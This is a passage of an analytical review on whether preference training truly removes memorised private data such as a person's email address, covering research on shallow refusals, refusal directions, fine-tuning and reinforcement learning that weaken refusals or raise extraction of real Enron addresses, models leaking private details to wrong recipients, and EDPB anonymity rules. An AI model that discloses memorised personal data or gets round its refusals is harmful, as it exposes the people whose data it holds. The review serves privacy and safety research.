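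| Training from the reference model makes small changes and leaves most of what the model learned in place | Empirical | Evidence that training erased the secret |
| An update that ignores the refusal can weaken it | Empirical, though the update's loss plainly contains no term that protects the refusal | Refusal examples in the update, or an update that doesn't affect the refusal |

A hypothetical model that has never seen the address illustrates the second premise. An engineer could set one idle neuron to make the model output the address after a long random password. The model would answer every ordinary prompt as before, but its weights would now contain the address.

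The third premise, that a small change to the weights leaves a memory intact, is the weakest. A single address might depend on very few of a model's billions of weights, so setting those few to zero could erase the address even though the total change is small. Researchers therefore have to find out what the change did, as well as measure its size.

If all four premises hold, it follows only that the secret may remain in the model and that an update may expose it. A model could therefore pass a test even though its refusal is fragile, but the premises aren't enough to show that any particular refusal is fragile.

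### What DPO changed in GPT-2

The best-known evidence for the third premise concerns toxic language. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) looked for the source of toxic text in GPT2-medium, a small older model with 24 layers, and then examined how DPO had affected it.

Each layer of such a model adds something to the hidden vector, the list of numbers that represents the text so far. Part of the addition comes from a block called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which has 4,096 neurons per layer in GPT2-medium. Neuron i has a key vector k<sub>i</sub>, which determines when it responds, and a value vector v<sub>i</sub>, which it adds to the hidden vector x:

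$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \varphi(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

The function φ is large when the hidden vector points the same way as the key and close to zero when the two point in opposite directions.

Lee and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier, to recognise toxic comments from the model's hidden vectors, and it was right 94 percent of the time. They then picked the 128 value vectors closest to the probe's direction and found that the top ones raised the probability of swear words and insults. To check that these vectors contributed to toxic output, they subtracted one from the last layer's hidden vector while the model generated text. The average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.305.

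Next, they applied DPO with pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations, which lowered the score to 0.208. The weights barely changed. For every set of weights in the model, including the toxic value vectors, the cosine similarity before and after training was above 0.99, where 1 means that the direction is unchanged. The toxic value vectors were still in the model, but the prompts that used to activate them now did so less.

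Many tiny changes in the earlier layers added up to a shift in the hidden vector, which can nearly silence a neuron without changing its key or value. For example, if a neuron's key is (1, 0) and the hidden vector is (2, 1), their inner product is 2 and the neuron is active. If training shifts the hidden vector by (−3, 0), the inner product becomes −1 and the neuron is nearly silent. A later update that happened to shift the hidden vector by (2, 0) would make the neuron active again.

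Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO had bypassed the toxic capability without removing it. They tested this directly by making a small edit to the weights, with no further training, which returned the toxicity score to 0.458, almost exactly its original level.

They hypothesize that the changes were small because the KL penalty in preference training discourages large ones. But DPO has no separate penalty that caps the change, and a low learning rate or a short run could also have kept the changes small. Training stopped after about 6,000 pairs.

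It's less clear how far the result applies to private information. Lee and colleagues did not study memorised facts or refusals. Toxic sentences consist mostly of words that the model needs for other purposes, so training could hardly erase the ability to write them without damaging the model. An address, however, is a single string that the model could lose with little effect on its other abilities. Still, Lee and colleagues show that DPO can sharply reduce a behaviour while leaving its source in place, so any untested claim that training has removed information is doubtful.

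### Later work on neurons and layers

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), Yang, Sondej and colleagues found that reducing the activity of toxic neurons explains only part of the drop in toxicity after DPO. They repeated the training on GPT2-medium and three newer models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Then, in each original model, they set the 256 most toxic neurons to their post-DPO activity and left the rest alone. This reproduced between 2.5 and 24 percent of the drop, depending on the model.

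The rest came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons. Slightly over half of the neurons moved the hidden vector away from toxicity, which outweighed the others' movement towards it. Yang and colleagues sorted the helpful neurons into four groups by whether their value vectors pointed towards or away from toxicity and whether their activations were positive or negative before training. Copying the activity of all four groups reduced toxicity more than DPO did in GPT2-medium and Mistral-7B. It reproduced about 85 percent of DPO's effect in Llama-3.1-8B and about 94 percent in Gemma-2-2B.

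Their value vectors from before and after training also had a cosine similarity of 0.99, so they confirm that the changes are small but dispute how those changes work. That figure allows more change than it seems to, because a vector can change by 14 percent of its length at a right angle and still have a similarity of 0.99 with the original.

Small changes to the weights can also reorganise a model's processing considerably. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, studied a task closer to private facts. The evidence in the prompt conflicts with what the model learned in training, and the preferred answer follows the prompt. DPO raised Llama-3-8B's share of preferred answers from 59 to 89 percent. The model has 32 attention layers, which move information between tokens. To see how DPO produced the change, the researchers switched off each layer in turn and measured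 how the balance between the two answers shifted.

DPO substantially altered the layers' effects, and eight layers switched from favouring one answer to favouring the other. The trained model gave the preferred answer much more often, but 11 layers still worked against that answer on average, and the result was statistically clear for eight of those 11. A large improvement in behaviour therefore need not mean that the opposing influences have gone. These results don't prove that the competing fact was recoverable, since a layer can oppose one answer without holding the other.

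### The first few tokens

Refusal training also appears to be shallow. According to Yang and colleagues, a 2024 study by Qi and colleagues found that safety training mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of an answer. Once a model has begun with an apology, the rest of the refusal is already likely, so training has less to change later in the answer.

DPO permits this, as in the example of the eight-token address. Training could instead spread the same reduction over all eight tokens, dividing each token's probability by about 2.3.

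| | First token | Each later token | Whole address | The rest, given the first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Change in the first token only | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.0005 | 0.48 |
| Change spread over all tokens | 0.385 | 0.385 | 0.0005 | 0.001 |

The two trained models have the same DPO loss if they give the refusal the same probability. Spreading the change protects the address better once someone has supplied the first token. But if 0.385 is still the highest probability of any token at each step, greedy decoding would print the whole address. Spreading the change is therefore not enough to remove the address, and it might not even withhold it.

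Qi and colleagues studied safety training in general. Privacy refusals also tend to begin with a few stock phrases, so a similar pattern seems likely, but developers would need to measure token by token to confirm it.

### A direction for refusal

Other researchers have looked for refusal in a model's hidden vectors. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, describe 2024 work by Arditi and colleagues that characterised refusal as a single direction. The usual way to find it is to run harmful and harmless prompts through the model, average the hidden vectors of each group at a chosen layer, and subtract one average from the other:

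$$r = \operatorname{mean}(h_{\text{harmful}}) - \operatorname{mean}(h_{\text{harmless}})$$

If one direction largely controls whether a model refuses across many topics, refusal works rather like a switch. There is no reason to expect such a general switch to contain Lindqvist's email address, and flipping it would not erase the address from elsewhere in the model. But a model that had lost the address could also have this switch. These experiments used harmful requests, and a request for a choir leader's email address may not activate the same direction.

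In *D-STEER*, Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) claim more broadly that DPO shifts all hidden vectors in nearly the same direction and teaches models "how to behave, not what to believe". They start from the relation behind the earlier "No" and "Never" example, in which training favours one token over another by moving the hidden vector along the difference between the two tokens' vectors. When they compared a 7-billion-parameter Llama model before and after DPO, the shifts for most prompts were almost parallel to the average shift.

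The relation is exact only for a single pair of tokens. *MetaSteer* (2026) notes that extending it to a general shift relies on a local approximation. Different pairs also have different directions, so the algebra alone doesn't imply a universal direction. The nearly parallel shifts are better evidence for one, but they come from the final layer, where a uniform change could result from varied changes in earlier layers. Talking about belief adds little when the data is private, because the practical issue is whether someone can recover a string.

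Work on other models provides some support for the idea that the change is compact. *Alignment may be localized* found the preference signal mainly in a small group of activations in the middle layers, and *GRAFT* found that alignment changes concentrate at depths that vary with the model's design. Yang and colleagues measured shifts across all MLP neurons, which is in some tension with these findings but need not contradict them, since many neurons can each contribute a little to a change in one direction.

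### Whether the training objective matters

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the training method changes how a model represents refusal internally. They trained separate versions of three base models, each with 8 or 9 billion parameters, using ordinary supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning on written reasoning, and ORPO. In all three models, the refusal directions after ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction after training on reasoning.

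The individual components differed too. In Llama-3.1-8B, one attention head (a subunit of an attention layer) opposed refusal after all three kinds of training. Its effect was −0.33 after ordinary fine-tuning, −0.20 after training on reasoning and −0.15 after ORPO. As in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a component that opposed the desired behaviour weakened but did not disappear.

But similar directions did not mean similar protection. The table gives the percentage of adversarial prompts that obtained a harmful answer:

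| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | With reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.8 | 45.3 | 21.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 44.2 | 38.6 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.3 | 36.6 | 18.8 |

The angle of the refusal direction is a poor predictor of how well the refusal holds. Ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO produced the most similar directions but very different success rates. The two supervised methods had close success rates, even though their directions were less similar.

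Nguyen and colleagues attribute the internal differences to the training objective. That conclusion is weaker for ORPO than for the two supervised methods because ORPO was also trained on different data. The supervised methods used 20,000 prompts, most of them harmless, but ORPO needs preference pairs, so the researchers built a separate set of 11,179 prompts for it. The experiment leaves out DPO and KTO, so whether those two methods store refusals differently is still an open question.

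### Whether safety has its own part of the weights

If a separate part of the weights controlled refusal, a developer could try to keep later training from changing that part. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for such a part in five Llama and Qwen models of up to 7 billion parameters.

Ponkshe and colleagues subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version and found the directions in which alignment had changed the weights most. Earlier work had treated these directions as a safety subspace that carries safety behaviour. The researchers then trained the aligned models on either mathematics problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of each update that lay within the supposed safety subspace. If the subspace were specific to safety, it should have captured more of the harmful update than of the mathematical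 one.

The subspace captured about the same share of both updates, and no more than a random subspace of equal size did. The part it captured had an unusually strong effect on behaviour, but it affected mathematical skill as well as harmfulness. In another experiment, models were trained on a mixture with 20 percent harmful examples. Removing the part of the update inside the subspace reduced their performance in mathematics as well as their harmfulness. Harmful and helpful prompts also produced overlapping patterns of activity.

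These results can be compatible with a single refusal direction, because two groups of hidden vectors can overlap heavily and still have different averages, and a direction can influence refusal while serving other purposes. The experiments are evidence against a linear subspace that carries only safety. They don't exclude a more complicated kind of separation, and a refusal about one person might be easier to isolate than safety as a whole.

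In the case of Lindqvist's company, the result makes the fourth premise harder to defeat in one way. The weight changes from training on bookkeeping may overlap with those from the refusal training, even though bookkeeping has nothing to do with her address.

### What European regulators ask

The difference between withholding and removal also matters in law. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, adopted Opinion 28/2024 on AI models at the request of Ireland's authority (National Law Review, *EDPB Publishes Opinion on Processing of Personal Data*, 2024). The opinion addresses, among other questions, when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous.

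The Board answers that such models are not always anonymous and that authorities must judge each case. For a model to count as anonymous, there must be an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model, including by probabilistic methods, and an insignificant likelihood that someone could obtain such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. The assessment must consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used", and IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* adds that this covers the means of the controller (the organisation responsible for the data) and of anyone else. The controller must supply evidence that the model is anonymous. The Board lists methods for doing so, which it describes as neither prescriptive nor exhaustive.

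A low leakage rate is evidence that queries rarely reveal the private data, but it is good evidence only if the test included determined attempts to get the data. It doesn't measure whether the data can be extracted directly from the model. PPC Land's *European data watchdog clarifies privacy rules for artificial intelligence models* reports the Board's view that training data may remain in a model even when nobody designed the model to reveal them. This is the situation after successful refusal training. The Board's test for anonymity also covers everyone whose data went into the model, so removing Lindqvist's address would not make the model anonymous if it could still disclose other people's data.

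The two likelihoods depend on who can do what with the model. Publishing the weights lets outsiders analyse and retrain it, while a chat service mostly limits them to queries. But keeping the weights private may not be enough for Lindqvist's company, because the means available to the controller also count, and the company intends to train the model again. If the company can foresee that an ordinary update might bring back her address, the model's refusal to reveal it today is weak evidence that the likelihood of disclosure is insignificant.

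## How later training brings disclosure back

The bookkeeping update could bring back Marta Lindqvist's email address in two ways. It could make the model refuse less often, or it could make the model better at recalling the address when it doesn't refuse. The chance that a request yields the address depends on both:

$$P(\text{disclosure}) = \big(1 - P(\text{refusal})\big) \times P(\text{correct address} \mid \text{no refusal})$$

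Suppose the model refuses 95 percent of requests and gets the address right in 10 percent of the answers it does give. It then discloses the address in 0.5 percent of cases. Disclosure rises to 2 percent if refusals drop to 80 percent, or if refusals stay at 95 percent and recall improves from 10 to 40 percent. The company can't tell from the leakage rate alone which of these happened.

A third failure affects contextual disclosure, which does not involve recalling private information from the weights. After an update, the model may misjudge who should receive it.

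Researchers have observed all three failures after training on data with no harmful purpose. Most of their experiments start from models with general safety training rather than models trained with DPO or KTO to withhold private information. The experiments are therefore good evidence that an update can cause these failures, but weak evidence of how often it would undo a privacy refusal.

### Fewer refusals after ordinary fine-tuning

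In the early study *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) took two models that refused most harmful requests and trained each for one pass on public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories that the developers' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5, and the table shows the percentage of answers with the worst rating.

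| Model | Training data | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5 | 31.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5 | 23.9 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6 | 12.1 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | 0 | 18.8 |

Qi and colleagues suggest two possible causes. The model may forget its earlier training, or data that reward helpfulness may counteract the reluctance that safety training instilled. Safety declined unevenly across categories, and malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning were consistently among those that weakened most. A company that tested its updated model on only one kind of request could therefore miss a decline in another.

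Adding refusals to the new training data helped only in part. Mixing 250 safety examples into Alpaca reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 31.8 to 21.8 percent, but with 1,000 examples it was still 22.1 percent, about four times the original rate. Both models are old, and none of these figures measures disclosure of memorised addresses. But the experiment showed that an update can weaken refusals even if it contains no examples of the behaviour they prevent.

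### Elasticity

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose a general explanation, which they call elasticity. They argue that further training tends to return a model to what it learned in pretraining because pretraining uses far more data than alignment does.

Their theory treats a language model as a compression program. A text with probability p needs a code of about −log₂ p bits, so the model compresses best the texts it finds most likely. Now imagine one model that compresses three datasets, where D₁ is the pretraining data, D₂ the alignment data and D₃ a small amount of new data. As D₃ grows, the model's compression of the other two changes, and the theorem compares the speeds:

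$$\frac{\text{rate of change for } D_2}{\text{rate of change for } D_1} = \Theta\left(\frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}\right)$$

The symbol Θ means the two sides differ by at most a constant factor. If pretraining used a trillion tokens and alignment a million, later training would weaken the effect of the alignment data roughly a million times faster than that of the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker one stretches more under the same pull.

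The theorem assumes that the model learns all three datasets together, each in proportion to its size. In practice, fine-tuning comes last and usually uses only the new data. The proof also assumes a particular statistical distribution for the texts, an assumption that Ji and colleagues call their main theoretical limitation. The result depends on the amount of new data but not on its content, such as whether it consists of bookkeeping questions or harmful answers.

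In one of two tests of the idea, they fine-tuned Llama models in stages and saved a copy after each stage. Training a later copy to imitate an earlier one gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, which they take as evidence that models resist moving away from pretraining. But some gaps were tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case), and the two losses were measured on different texts, so the earlier copies' answers may have been easier to predict.

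In the other experiment, they trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers and then on a smaller number of unsafe ones. Models that had seen more safe answers started out safer, but they deteriorated faster and were less safe by the time the decline levelled off. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. The lower final safety is the more interesting result, since starting out safer would explain a larger drop but not why these models ended up less safe than the others. It doesn't fit easily with the theorem, because if robustness grows with the size of a dataset, ten times as many safe examples should have made the safe behaviour more durable.

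The second stage of training directly opposed the first, so the experiment doesn't show that harmless data cause the same rebound. Elasticity also gives no clear prediction about a single secret, because the theory describes whole datasets. A few hundred refusals about Lindqvist's address are a tiny dataset compared with a pretraining corpus, but so is the choir web page from which the model learned the address. A model could drift back towards pretraining in general without recovering the address.

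### Which training objective does the damage

The loss used in the update may matter as well as the data. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity with six objectives: supervised fine-tuning, DPO, ORPO, supervised training with a KL penalty, conditional fine-tuning and inoculation prompting. Conditional fine-tuning adds a control label to each prompt. Inoculation prompting requests an undesirable behaviour in some training prompts so that the model associates the behaviour with the request. The researchers then measured how often prompts designed to get round refusals succeeded.

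They report little difference between objectives after 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training. At 200,000 to 400,000 tokens, supervised fine-tuning and DPO had weakened refusals most, and ORPO had weakened them least. After 800,000 tokens of mathematics, the success rate was 8.7 percent for ORPO and 9.3 percent for inoculation prompting. However, the ORPO model solved only 60.0 percent of the problems, compared with 73.5 percent for the model trained with inoculation prompting.

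The results are less clear when averaged across all amounts of training. For the mathematics data, average success rates were 6.8 percent for ORPO, 8.5 percent for supervised fine-tuning, 9.1 percent for DPO and 11.5 percent for the KL penalty. The KL penalty had the highest rate even though the paper presents it as protective. For the other three subjects, every average was between 10.8 and 12.4 percent, with a margin of nearly 2 points either way, so the averages are too close to show a difference between the objectives.

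Two formulas in the paper add to the uncertainty. The DPO loss has no reference model, so it differs from standard DPO. The KL version subtracts the penalty from a loss that training is supposed to minimise, which would reward the model for moving away from the reference. The minus sign may be a misprint, but if the code matches the formula, it would explain why the penalty worked poorly.

ORPO's advantage may also come partly from its data. Its pairs contrasted safe with unsafe answers, so the model was still trained to answer safely while it learned mathematics. DPO used the same kind of pairs and did worse, which suggests that ORPO's supervised term on the preferred answer also helped. A bookkeeping dataset would normally contain no such pairs, and switching the company's update from supervised fine-tuning to ORPO would not add any.

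*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) found that DPO on harmless preference pairs, drawn from people's ordinary votes between chatbot answers, can weaken refusals. Refusal of unsafe requests fell by 9.1 percentage points overall, with a drop of 1.6 points on one benchmark and 15.5 on another. The overall drop was 6.8 points when the final stretch of pretraining had included safety data. What a model learns before alignment can therefore affect how well its refusals survive, although the difference here was modest.

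*When Do Model Internals Help* (2026) is closer to the case of Lindqvist's company, because its models were trained for safety with DPO before a harmless update. In most of the settings tested, DPO left the models harder to attack than methods that steer a model's internal activity, both before and after the update. However, attacks could still become substantially more successful after the update. A refusal learned through DPO may therefore be relatively durable but still weaken considerably.

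A company that notices its model disclosing private information again can repeat the training. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, found that DPO was generally the most effective of six methods for restoring refusals, though it somewhat weakened the model's other abilities.

### Reinforcement learning that improves recall

Later training can also change what a model retrieves from its weights. Zhang and Mireshghallah tested this in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (August 2026). They used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. Developers mostly use RLVR for mathematical and logical reasoning, but these experiments used 1,052 short factual questions with answers from Wikipedia.

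The model wrote 16 answers to each question. An answer scored 1 if it contained the correct text, 0.1 if it didn't, and 0 if it was empty. The training algorithm then compared each score rᵢ with the mean μ and standard deviation s of the 16 scores:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{s}$$

Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If four of the 16 answers are correct, the mean is 0.325 and the standard deviation is about 0.39, so A is 1.73 for the correct answers and −0.58 for the others. A refusal earns 0.1, the same as a wrong answer, so training makes refusing less likely whenever another answer to the question is correct. This happens even though no question asks for anything the model should withhold.

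Zhang and Mireshghallah describe the training questions as free of PII. The questions contain no email addresses, but the paper's example is a question about a named person's date of birth. Such a question has much the same form as the privacy test, since the model receives a name and must recall a detail about that person. The training was harmless, but it resembled the test more than training on bookkeeping questions would.

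The researchers tested the models on 200 pairs of names and email addresses from the Enron emails, leaving out addresses that match any of six common patterns, such as first name and surname separated by a dot. They asked for each address in five wordings, sampled ten answers per wording, and counted only exact matches. In a separate prompt, they asked each model to list whatever Enron addresses it could.

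| Model | Recall before | Recall after | Refusals before (%) | Refusals after (%) | Real addresses listed before | Real addresses listed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.005 | 0.050 | 86.33 | 81.20 | 0 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.050 | 0.135 | 12.88 | 7.30 | 5 | 65 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.155 | 0.370 | 8.78 | 8.78 | 50 | 83 |

After training on facts, DeepSeek-V3.1 disclosed 74 of the 200 addresses, up from 31, while its refusal rate stayed the same. This is strong evidence that such training can increase disclosure without reducing refusals. DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest of the three models, had the largest absolute increase but the smallest relative one (2.4 times, compared with ten times for Qwen3-8B), though the models differ in much more than size.

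The researchers also tested 100 decoys, and in the Qwen3-8B run they plot, the model recovered none of the decoy addresses at any point. This result is less conclusive than it sounds because the decoys don't closely match the real records. Each decoy address combines a piece of a name with a two-digit number, which nobody could guess. The real set may still contain guessable addresses, such as one that begins with "bob" for an employee listed as Robert. Better guessing of nicknames would therefore raise recall on the real addresses and leave the decoys at zero.

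The lists provide some further support. About 82 percent of the addresses that DeepSeek-V3.1 listed were genuine, both before and after training, so it did not produce more real addresses merely by inventing more addresses. But this check counted any address in the Enron corpus as genuine, including those that follow common patterns, and a model could construct many of those from an employee's name.

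### Whether refusal was really retained

The refusal rate fell by more than 5 percentage points in both Qwen models, although Zhang and Mireshghallah conclude that refusal was largely retained. Qwen3.5-397B lost over two fifths of its refusals. The rate was unchanged only in DeepSeek-V3.1, where it started below 9 percent and had little room to fall.

Qwen3-8B is the most relevant of the three models to Lindqvist's company because it is the only one that usually refused. The share of requests it did not refuse rose from 13.7 to 18.8 percent. If the model had recalled addresses as often in the newly answered requests as in the others, disclosure would have risen by a little over a third, far less than the tenfold increase. But the model may have refused most often when it knew the address, in which case a small fall in refusals could release many correct answers. Comparing recall on only the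 requests it answered both before and after training would help separate the effect of fewer refusals from that of better recall.

The researchers tested each model repeatedly during training and reported results from the checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, with the highest recall. They used the same 200 pairs to choose the checkpoint and to score it, which tends to exaggerate the gain, and refusal may have been higher or lower at other checkpoints. They also counted refusals using a list of phrases, so they would miss any refusal worded differently. The size of the effect is uncertain because they did only one run per model and used one collection of emails, although chance is unlikely to explain DeepSeek-V3.1's 43 additional addresses.

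The runs used no KL penalty. Adding one might have reduced the increase in disclosure, but it would have competed with a reward for recalling obscure facts, the skill the training was meant to improve.

Other training on harmless tasks doesn't always have this effect. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) found that task fine-tuning had no consistent effect on how much training data Llama-2 models leaked, though leakage sometimes rose. Rewarding factual recall may be more likely to expose memorised data than training on a task that needs little recall. It also differs from relearning after NPO, where a little further training brings back facts that unlearning had suppressed, because the models rewarded for recall had never undergone unlearning.

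### Worse judgement about recipients

After supervised fine-tuning, an assistant can start passing private details to the wrong people even though it still refuses harmful requests. Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Collapse*, found this in five OpenAI models and Llama-3-8B. They generated 3,000 office requests, each with two answers that complete the task equally well. In the control version, the assistant asks before it uses information from other sources, while in the helpful version it uses whatever it can access. For example, when a user asks about her last appointment, both answers give the doctor and the time, but in the helpful version the assistant adds that it noticed she was discussing back pain and has found some articles.

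They trained one copy of each model on the helpful answers and another on the control answers, then tested both on the 493 scenarios of PrivacyLens. In one scenario, a bank manager asks his assistant to send his son some tips on saving for a school project, and the manager's notes include a customer's balance. The model has to decide whether the message may mention the balance. The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which each model protected the private information.

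| Model | Before | After control training | After helpful training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91.1 | 91.1 | 5.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.5 | 82.0 | 50.5 |
| GPT-4o | 95.3 | 79.3 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.2 | 82.6 | 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.5 | 65.8 | 39.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 72.4 | 62.0 | 24.6 |

Goel and colleagues report changes relative to the starting score, so GPT-4.1's drop from 91.1 to 5.6 counts as a 94 percent fall. They report that scores fell by an average of 70.2 percent after helpful training and less than 1.5 percent after control training. The scores in their appendix contradict the control figure. GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B each lost between 14 and 17 percent after control training, and the average loss across all six models is about 7.5 percent. Helpful training still lowered scores far more than control training did.

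The helpful data were also less benign than the paper suggests. They were generated with a prompt for "boundary-crossing" replies, each with a note on the privacy norm it broke. In the examples, the assistant uses a person's information to help that same person, so no stranger learns anything. Even so, the data taught the models to ignore a boundary. The 70.2 percent figure reflects training that rewarded this behaviour thousands of times, so it is a poor estimate of what a bookkeeping update would do.

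In the test, the model answered yes or no to whether including the private detail would be acceptable, and only "no" counted as correct. GPT-4o-mini's final score of 1.6 percent means it approved almost every disclosure, whereas random answers would have scored about 50 percent. Because the test had no scenarios in which sharing was right, it can't distinguish a model that has lost its judgement from one that now says yes to everything. The model's answers also don't show what it would send.

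A second benchmark, CIMemories, comes closer to real behaviour. The models wrote messages with access to a user's stored memories, and another model judged whether the messages included anything inappropriate. The average relative fall was only about 15 percent. In GPT-4.1, roughly three quarters of the leaks involved stored details that the task did not need, most often home addresses. For example, an assistant might give a user's home address to a stranger who replied to her advertisement.

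### Ordinary dialogue, code and mathematics

Real datasets better represent ordinary updates. Goel and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini on 3,000 examples from each of several such datasets and measured the relative drop in their PrivacyLens scores.

| Training data | GPT-4o-mini (%) | GPT-4.1-mini (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about emotional situations | 24.3 | 20.4 |
| The same, with irrelevant demographic details about the user | 33.3 | 22.1 |
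| The same, with demographic and financial details | 28.5 | 24.2 |
| Customer-support conversations | 17.1 | 18.9 |
| Code that logs its internal variables | 20.2 | 18.8 |

Training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, produced a change of only 1.7 percent. The content of the training data therefore matters a great deal, and dataset size alone cannot explain the effect. Goel and colleagues suggest that in all the harmful datasets, any available information is treated as fit to use. This is plausible for the conversations, but for the code they would need a comparison with the same programs without the logging, since any code might have had the same effect.

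Other tests did not reveal that the models trained on emotional and customer-support conversations had begun disclosing private information again. Their scores on AgentHarm, which measures compliance with malicious tasks, changed by at most 2 percent, and their common-sense reasoning stayed the same or improved.

Showing a model up to 256 examples of the helpful style in its prompt did not significantly reduce its privacy scores, so the effect appears to require changing the weights. Some training examples also seem to matter more than others. When the researchers removed the 10% of emotional conversations that moved the model's internal activity furthest from protective answers, the drop in GPT-4o-mini's privacy score shrank from 24.3 to 14.9 percent. They don't report the result of removing a random 10%, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from choosing those particular examples.

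### The change inside the model

To look for the cause, Goel and colleagues compared Llama-3-8B before and after helpful training on 50 PrivacyLens scenarios. They used the logit lens, a technique that converts the hidden vector at each layer into token probabilities. The original model's early layers favoured neither answer, but its late layers strongly favoured the protective one. After helpful training, the final layers slightly favoured disclosure instead.

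They also computed a privacy direction from protective and leaky answers, in the same way as a refusal direction. The corresponding direction for common-sense questions hardly changed with training. The privacy directions before and after training diverged sharply from about layer 25, and their cosine similarity was −0.75 in the last layer, so the direction had largely reversed. The last layer produces the answer, so a reversal there partly reflects the fact that the model now says yes. The divergence in the preceding layers is more informative, although it was measured in only one model.

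Goel and colleagues conclude that training on helpful answers overwrites privacy norms, but another of their experiments suggests that the norms can survive in some form. In that experiment, every helpful answer in the training data followed a prompt containing a marker word. The models later protected information in prompts without the marker and leaked more in prompts with it, so the same weights could support both behaviours. But those models had also trained on control answers, which may have preserved the protective behaviour.

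All these results come from supervised fine-tuning. The paper doesn't establish whether DPO or reinforcement learning would have the same effect, and it doesn't test whether models trained specifically to protect privacy would be less likely to lose that behavior.

### Private data in the update itself

Later training can also add new private information to a model. In *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, Choudhari and Singh trained open chat models of up to 8 billion parameters on 5,000 real message pairs from a booking service, with the PII either left in or removed. On average, the models gave strong refusals to 42.6 percent of harmful prompts before this training and to less than 10 percent afterwards.

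Refusals fell most when the training data contained PII. These models also included personal information in more than 10 percent of their answers to harmful prompts, and sometimes in replies to philosophical questions. Swapping the roles in the conversations reduced these leaks but did not reliably restore refusals. Since the leaks followed training with PII, they more likely came from the booking messages than from pretraining. If so, the models were disclosing newly memorised information rather than returning to old disclosures.

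Training on personal records doesn't always increase total leakage. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found more leakage of every type after fine-tuning on one synthetic dataset. On a small set of pathology records, total leakage fell, but the model disclosed more names, which can identify patients. Applying DPO to the model trained on the synthetic data reduced its leakage of names and addresses.

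If Lindqvist's address reappears after an update, the company should search the new training data for it. If the address is there, the model may have learned it again, and removing it from the data would be a sensible first repair. If it isn't there, the model probably retained the address from before the update, unless it was guessing.

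## Merging, quantisation and pruning

Marta Lindqvist's company can also change its model's weights without further training. It might merge the model with a partner's accounting model, round the weights so that the model fits on a laptop, or set some of them to zero so that it runs faster. The standard methods for all three include no step to protect the model's refusals. Attackers can exploit the same operations, but attacks are poor evidence of what happens in ordinary use.

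### Task vectors

Merging combines models with the same architecture, usually versions of one base model that different teams have fine-tuned. A task vector, a term from 2022 work by Ilharco and colleagues, is the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and the base model's. A merge adds a weighted sum of these vectors to the base model:

$$\tau_i = \theta_i - \theta_{\mathrm{base}}, \qquad \theta_{\mathrm{merged}} = \theta_{\mathrm{base}} + \sum_i \lambda_i \tau_i$$

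Each λ<sub>i</sub> sets how much of one model's training goes into the merge. With two models and both constants at 0.5, the result is the average of their weights.

Suppose the model declines a request for Lindqvist's address if an internal refusal score reaches 0.7. The base model and the accounting model, which never had privacy training, both score 0, and privacy training adds 1.0. If the score changes in proportion to the weights, an equal merge scores 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, so the merged model no longer refuses. To keep the refusal, the company would need to give the privacy-trained model a λ of at least 0.7. The λ values need not add up to one, so the company could also add both task vectors at full strength, but larger changes are more likely to interfere with each other.

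The merge may not weaken the memory of the address. If the base model learned the address in pretraining, the memory is in θ<sub>base</sub>, which the formula includes in full whatever the values of λ, so the merge halves the weight change from the refusal training but keeps the memory. If the company's model learned the address during fine-tuning, the merge would dilute both the refusal and the memory.

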